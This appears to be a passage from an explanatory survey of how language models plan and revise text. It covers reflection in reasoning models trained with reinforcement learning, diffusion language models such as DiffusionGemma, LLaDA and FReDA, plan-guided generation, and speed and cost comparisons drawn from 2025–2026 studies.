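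Zhang and colleagues tested it on 20 topics with GPT-5.4 as the writer and Qwen 3.5 Plus as the judge. The articles scored 82.1 out of 100, against 74.1 for articles the same model wrote in its default way. They also beat STORM, a 2024 system that gathers material through simulated conversations between writers and experts, by 58.8 to 51.0 out of 70 for structure and content. No human raters took part. The results also do not show how much the audit contributed, because the system added planning, web research and images as well.

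Recurring faults in the judge's reports then led to eight new rules in the system's instructions, such as a minimum number of sources and a mandatory conclusion, and the system wrote all 20 articles again. The average score rose from 82.90 to 86.95, almost entirely because of better content. But three articles got worse, including the one on autonomous agents, which lost five points and had fewer references and less academic depth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that uniform rules do not suit every topic.

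If the system had used the judge's scores to choose between the old and new version of each article, it would have avoided these losses. The average gain would have been 4.5 points instead of 4.05, with no extra writing.

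## Can a model plan and revise inside a single call?

The document systems in the previous section plan and revise through chains of calls, but two kinds of model can do some of this inside one call. Reasoning models draft and check in their thinking tokens before they answer. *Diffusion language models* start with a rough or random version of a whole passage and refine all of it over several passes.

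### How training on final answers leads to long thinking

Reasoning models mostly learn to think at length through reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The program doesn't check the thinking, so habits that lead to more correct answers tend to become more common, such as checking a step or dropping an approach and starting again. Longer reasoning doesn't reduce the reward unless the developers add a penalty for it. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning often increases autoregressive models' reward by making their reasoning longer.

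For the earlier bat-and-ball puzzle, a model might first calculate that the ball costs 10 cents, then find that the two would cost $1.20 together, change its answer to 5 cents, and check the new answer twice more before replying.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models change their answers like this. The study used 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Another model marked every line that contained a possible final answer, and people accepted 94% of the 426 marks they checked. The paper counts everything after the first *candidate answer* as *reflection*. In the puzzle, 10 cents is the first candidate, the change to 5 cents is a corrective reflection, and the later checks are confirmatory.

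More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, less than 2% of reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one. Depending on the model, reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These corrections are more valuable than they seem from the 2% figure, because a model that already has the right answer has nothing to correct. When Kang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-8B's thinking at the first candidate answer found by a small detector, the model used 30% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing to think had therefore reduced its error rate from 19.1% to 15.3%, or by about a fifth. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from the detector stopping at a line that was not really an answer.

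Training on long reflections mostly improved the first answer. The researchers cut the same model-written solutions after the first candidate or after the sixth, and trained two small models on equal numbers of tokens from each set. The longer examples raised accuracy by about 4 points, 3.75 of which came from better first candidates. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models, which gained 7.7 and 4.6 points on the first candidate and at most 0.3 from reflection. SCoRe's bonus for repairs is meant to counter this tendency for training to improve the first answer more than the revision.

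Adding more examples of successful corrections did not help either. The chance that a wrong candidate would lead to a right one stayed between about 4% and 6%, whether none or all of the training problems came with such an example. Kang and colleagues suggest that long reflections help because they show the model several routes to an answer, which improves its first attempt at the next problem.

### Revision before the first answer

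This way of counting leaves out any revision before the first candidate answer. For example, a model may try a formula, find that it gives a negative length, and start again. Most of the benefit may come from these early revisions.

*FoE* (2026) offers some evidence for this by comparing the first complete solution in a model's thinking with the solutions that follow it. Within the first solution, 67.1% of the model's responses to errors were true corrections and 32.4% were fake corrections, which changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic. In later solutions, 64.2% were fake corrections, 31.1% were refusals to correct, and less than 5% were true corrections.

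Even a small model can sometimes find the step where its reasoning went wrong. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), researchers planted one error in a chain of arithmetic or a solved equation and asked a four-billion-parameter Qwen model for the earliest wrong step. The model often chose the right step but sometimes chose a later one. Finding a planted error when asked is easier than noticing a mistake unprompted, though, and Tsui found that models without thinking tokens often needed a cue such as "Wait" to correct themselves.

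Results for Gemma 4, an open model Google released in 2026, show the effect of thinking as a whole. The 26-billion-parameter version solved 88.3% of the AIME 2026 competition problems with thinking and 80.0% without it. Thinking raised its score on simulated airline customer service from 51% to 76% but made no difference on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. It also roughly quadrupled the average number of tokens the model wrote across seven benchmarks, from 1,816 to 7,207. As with the thinking budgets and revision rounds in the cost section, the extra tokens are worthwhile only on some tasks.

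### Needless checking after a wrong hunch

An unreliable first guess seems to trigger some reflection. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, propose that a model forms a quick guess as soon as it reads a question and keeps checking when its reasoning leads to a different answer. To measure the guess, they had each model answer every question 64 times without reasoning first. DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right for 3.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, while its reasoned answers were right for 76.7%.

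For each model and task, the researchers split the questions in half by how far the guesses were from the reasoned answer. Thinking was 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger gap. In the two combinations of model and task they examined more closely, the models took about as long to reach a first answer whatever the gap, so harder questions do not explain the extra length.

They then tested the cause by deleting the question from the prompt as soon as a 14-billion-parameter model reached its first answer. On AIME 2024, that answer came after about 5,000 tokens. The model went on to a total of 10,796 tokens with the question in view and 7,706 without it. Across the tasks they tested, deleting the question cut the reasoning after the first answer by 31% to 53%. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on letter counting and rose from 63.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, a difference of one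 problem out of 30.

A wrong guess therefore works like the critics in an earlier section that objected to correct specifications, except that the model usually returns to its correct answer at the end. When Dang and colleagues trained the model to make wrong guesses, it reflected more, and when they trained it to make accurate ones, it reflected less. However, deleting the question would be a bad idea for most writing. A model that could not see the request for the email to Priya, for example, could not check whether its draft mentioned the signed form.

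### How a diffusion language model writes

Thinking tokens are still generated from left to right, whereas a diffusion model can change its early words later. Researchers first used diffusion widely for images, where a network learns to turn random noise into a picture over many small steps.

DiffusionGemma is a version of the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 that Google retrained to write this way. It works on a *canvas* of 256 tokens, or about 190 words:

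1. The model fills the canvas with random tokens.
2. It reads the prompt and the whole canvas, and computes probabilities for the right token at every position at once.
3. It draws a token for each position, keeps those it is surest of, and puts new random tokens everywhere else.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 48 times, but stops early when its predictions are confident and have not changed since the last pass.
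5. It fixes the finished canvas as part of the text and starts another one.

A token the model keeps in one pass can still change in the next, until the canvas is finished. A masked diffusion model such as LLaDA-8B starts with a placeholder at every position and gradually replaces the placeholders with words. By contrast, in the standard version of this design, a word stays fixed once the model has revealed it, so the model can write the end of a sentence before the beginning but cannot revise either.

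The 100-word email to Priya would fit on one DiffusionGemma canvas. The model could put "because" in an early pass, then replace it in a later one, since the request gives no reason to put after it. A 1,500-word draft would need about eight canvases, and by the time the model reached the conclusion, it could no longer change the introduction, just as in autoregressive generation.

Google DeepMind illustrates the difference with the prompt "Solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9²", which also asks for the answer before the reasoning. Without thinking tokens, Gemma 4 began with −1, worked out −25 below it, and had to add a correction. DiffusionGemma's leading answer was also −1 at first, but it changed to −15 and then to −25 as the model filled in the reasoning further along the canvas. This took no more than five passes, and the reader saw only the right answer. Having to answer before reasoning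 also produced the snowballed hallucinations of 2023.

The number of passes also adapts to the task. Ye and colleagues described in 2024 how diffusion models can use more computation on harder problems. DiffusionGemma averages about 9 passes per canvas on school mathematics and 17 on competitive programming.

A model that can change early words can't necessarily plan. DiffusionGemma solved none of the test Sudoku puzzles until Google trained it on Sudoku, even though diffusion should suit a puzzle in which digits in distant cells have to be consistent. After the training, it solved 84.4% of them and needed about 11 passes instead of 41. This before-and-after comparison does not show how an autoregressive model would have done with the same training.

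### Why the order still matters

Each pass updates the positions in parallel, so the token picked at one position cannot depend on those picked elsewhere in the same pass. Neighbouring tokens can therefore fail to fit together. In rare cases, DiffusionGemma repeats a word, as in "the the the".

Writing later words first can also be harmful, since a word fixed far ahead may depend on a calculation that the model has not yet written. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026) compares rules for choosing which words a diffusion model fixes next. On school mathematics problems, rules that fixed words only at the frontier, where the finished text ends, beat rules that fixed confident words anywhere in the window by 3 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model. Fixing several words per pass instead of one changed accuracy by at most two points, so parallel writing did little damage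 as long as the model extended the text roughly from left to right.

*Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma already tends to settle earlier stretches of text before later ones, though with much disorder within each stretch. For structured data in JSON, where the braces and field names are predictable, the order was close to random.

### Quality and speed against a model of the same size

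DiffusionGemma allows an unusually clean comparison because the same retrained network can also write one token at a time. The table compares both modes with the original Gemma 4, all with thinking enabled. Scores are percentages. Gemma 4's speed includes a standard technique in which a small helper model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them.

| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, whole canvas |
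|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 98.7 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| Tokens per second | 303 | 204 | 1,479 |

Diffusion barely lowered scores on the easy tests but lowered them a lot on the hardest. Of the 19 points lost in competition mathematics, about four were lost with the retraining and 15 with the switch to writing a whole canvas at once. Shorter reasoning may explain part of the gap. DiffusionGemma wrote an average of about 4,000 tokens per problem when using the canvas, compared with about 7,200 for Gemma 4, and Google DeepMind lists the shorter reasoning among the model's limitations.

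Refining a canvas did not replace thinking tokens either. Without thinking, DiffusionGemma's score on AIME 2026 fell from 69.1% to 50.8%, a much larger drop than Gemma 4's. A hard problem can need thousands of tokens of working, which is too much to fit in one canvas and revise at once.

Diffusion is faster because one pass over the canvas yields about 20 finished tokens but takes only about 3.2 times as long as producing one token the usual way. At the average lengths and speeds above, a response takes about 2.7 seconds with diffusion and 24 seconds with Gemma 4. Above roughly 32 simultaneous requests, however, Gemma 4 produces more text in total on the same hardware, so a large provider may not be able to offer diffusion more cheaply.

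### Giving a diffusion model a plan

The weakness in reasoning may arise because a diffusion model has to settle the first and last steps of an argument together, while both are still unclear. St Sauver (2026), in *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, calls this a coordination problem and tries to fix it with a written plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem, and LLaDA-8B receives it in the prompt, so every position can refer to it from the first pass onward.

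The table shows the percentage of problems solved without and with a plan, for LLaDA-8B and for the autoregressive Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | LLaDA-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 75.6 → 87.2 | 82.0 → 87.7 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 35.8 → 41.8 | 43.0 → 49.6 |
| Programming | 37.2 → 50.0 | 45.7 → 47.0 |
| Reaching a target number from three others | 19.1 → 31.2 | 19.1 → 31.2 |

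The diffusion model gained much more than the autoregressive model on two of the four tasks, which fits the coordination explanation. But the autoregressive model gained just as much on the number puzzle and slightly more on the harder mathematics. Doubling the number of passes without a plan added only 3.7 points in school mathematics, so extra refinement was no substitute for a plan.

LLaDA-8B followed the plan's strategy more than its details. Plans with the wrong strategy cut accuracy by 16.3 points, compared with 1.1 points for plans with altered numbers. LLaDA-8B's own plans did not help, and plans from small Llama models lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 6.8 points. Much of the gain may therefore come from Claude working out how to solve the problem. The plan also requires a separate call, which costs about $0.002 and takes about two seconds per problem.

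### Pausing to plan without words

Lovelace and colleagues put the planning step inside the model. Their system, STAR-LDM, combines the 2019 model GPT-2 Large with a small diffusion component. After reading the opening of a text, it pauses and refines 768 random numbers over 50 steps into a representation of what the next passage should mean. This representation then guides the model as it writes the passage from left to right in the usual way.

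In one demonstration, researchers gave a model the opening "I went to the carnival and" along with the representation of a continuation about winning a fish. The words whose probability rose most included "gold fish" and "named", which convey the story's content. The plan thus influences the content, while ordinary next-word prediction handles the grammar.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared endings for 200 short stories and rated STAR-LDM's higher than those of the larger GPT-2 XL over 70% of the time for coherence and common sense. On eight sets of multiple-choice questions, STAR-LDM averaged 47.6%, compared with 43.6% for GPT-2 Large and 46.7% for a model about one and a half times its size. STAR-LDM scored lower than GPT-2 Large on three of the sets.

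These models are all tiny by current standards, and they were tested on a sentence or a short passage. Once the model starts writing, it cannot change its plan unless it pauses again, and a person cannot read or correct the plan as they could a written outline.

### Rewriting the whole draft in a loop

*Forward-Free Diffusion Language Models with BPTT-Free Looped Refinement* (Sun, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes FReDA, a model that comes closer to a draft-and-revise loop. Most diffusion models learn by repairing text that a program has damaged, for example by hiding words at random. When they generate text, their own drafts contain different errors, such as fluent words that do not belong. FReDA instead learns from its own drafts. It produces a draft, takes the whole draft as input, and predicts a better version, which training compares with the correct text.

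FReDA can also combine refinement with sampling. At each pass it proposes several new versions of the draft in parallel, and a scorer selects one to carry forward. This resembles best-of-N, except that the selection happens after every pass and the scorer has been trained to judge, unlike the small models in Mirzaei's tests. No step produces a written critique that a person or program could inspect or correct along the way.

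FReDA, a diffusion model with four billion parameters, scored 5 to 15 points higher than diffusion models with seven to eight billion on four tests of reasoning and programming, and ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast. These results do not show that it matches an autoregressive model of its own size.

### Speeds outside the laboratory

Inception sells diffusion models under the name Mercury. The company says Mercury 2 generates 1,009 tokens per second, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. Google DeepMind measured about 600 through the public service, and the difference may be due to the hardware or the load on the service. At its high reasoning setting, Mercury 2 solved 91.7% of the AIME 2026 problems, more than Gemma 4, but Mercury 2's size is not public.

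The newer Mercury 2.5, released in September 2026, generates 1,107 tokens per second at a regular price of $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.75 per million output tokens, according to *Introducing Mercury 2.5* by Stefano Ermon, who runs Inception. Ermon compares its quality with that of small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. DiffusionGemma generates more than 700 tokens per second on a high-end consumer graphics card, according to Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide*.

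At such speeds, the draft and one round of revision that took 90 seconds in the cost section would take Mercury 2.5 about four seconds and cost about half a cent. Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost even less at the prices given earlier, so Mercury's main advantage is the shorter wait.

In *DiffResearch*, Gazzaev, Gavrilov and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this speed remains in a full research system. Their program plans a report, searches for academic papers and writes the text. They ran it on 100 research tasks, once with DiffusionGemma and once with Gemma 4, and changed nothing else. A report took 11.9 seconds on average with DiffusionGemma and 71.5 with Gemma 4. Planning took 3.7 seconds instead of 39.3 and writing 5.1 instead of 59.8, while search time hardly changed. Gemma 4 ran without the helper that guesses tokens ahead, so the gap is somewhat larger than it would be in a well-tuned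 system.

An AI judge gave both models' reports about 0.390 on a scale from 0 to 1. But DiffusionGemma's English reports averaged 6.7 citations, against 10.1 for Gemma 4, and its Chinese reports averaged 3.3, against 8.5. The researchers also checked 50 claims from ten reports, some by each model, against the sources the writer had received. The sources fully supported only 14 of the claims and did not establish 26. Neither model had a step that checked each claim before the report went out, though DiffusionGemma, the faster one, would have had time for several such checks.
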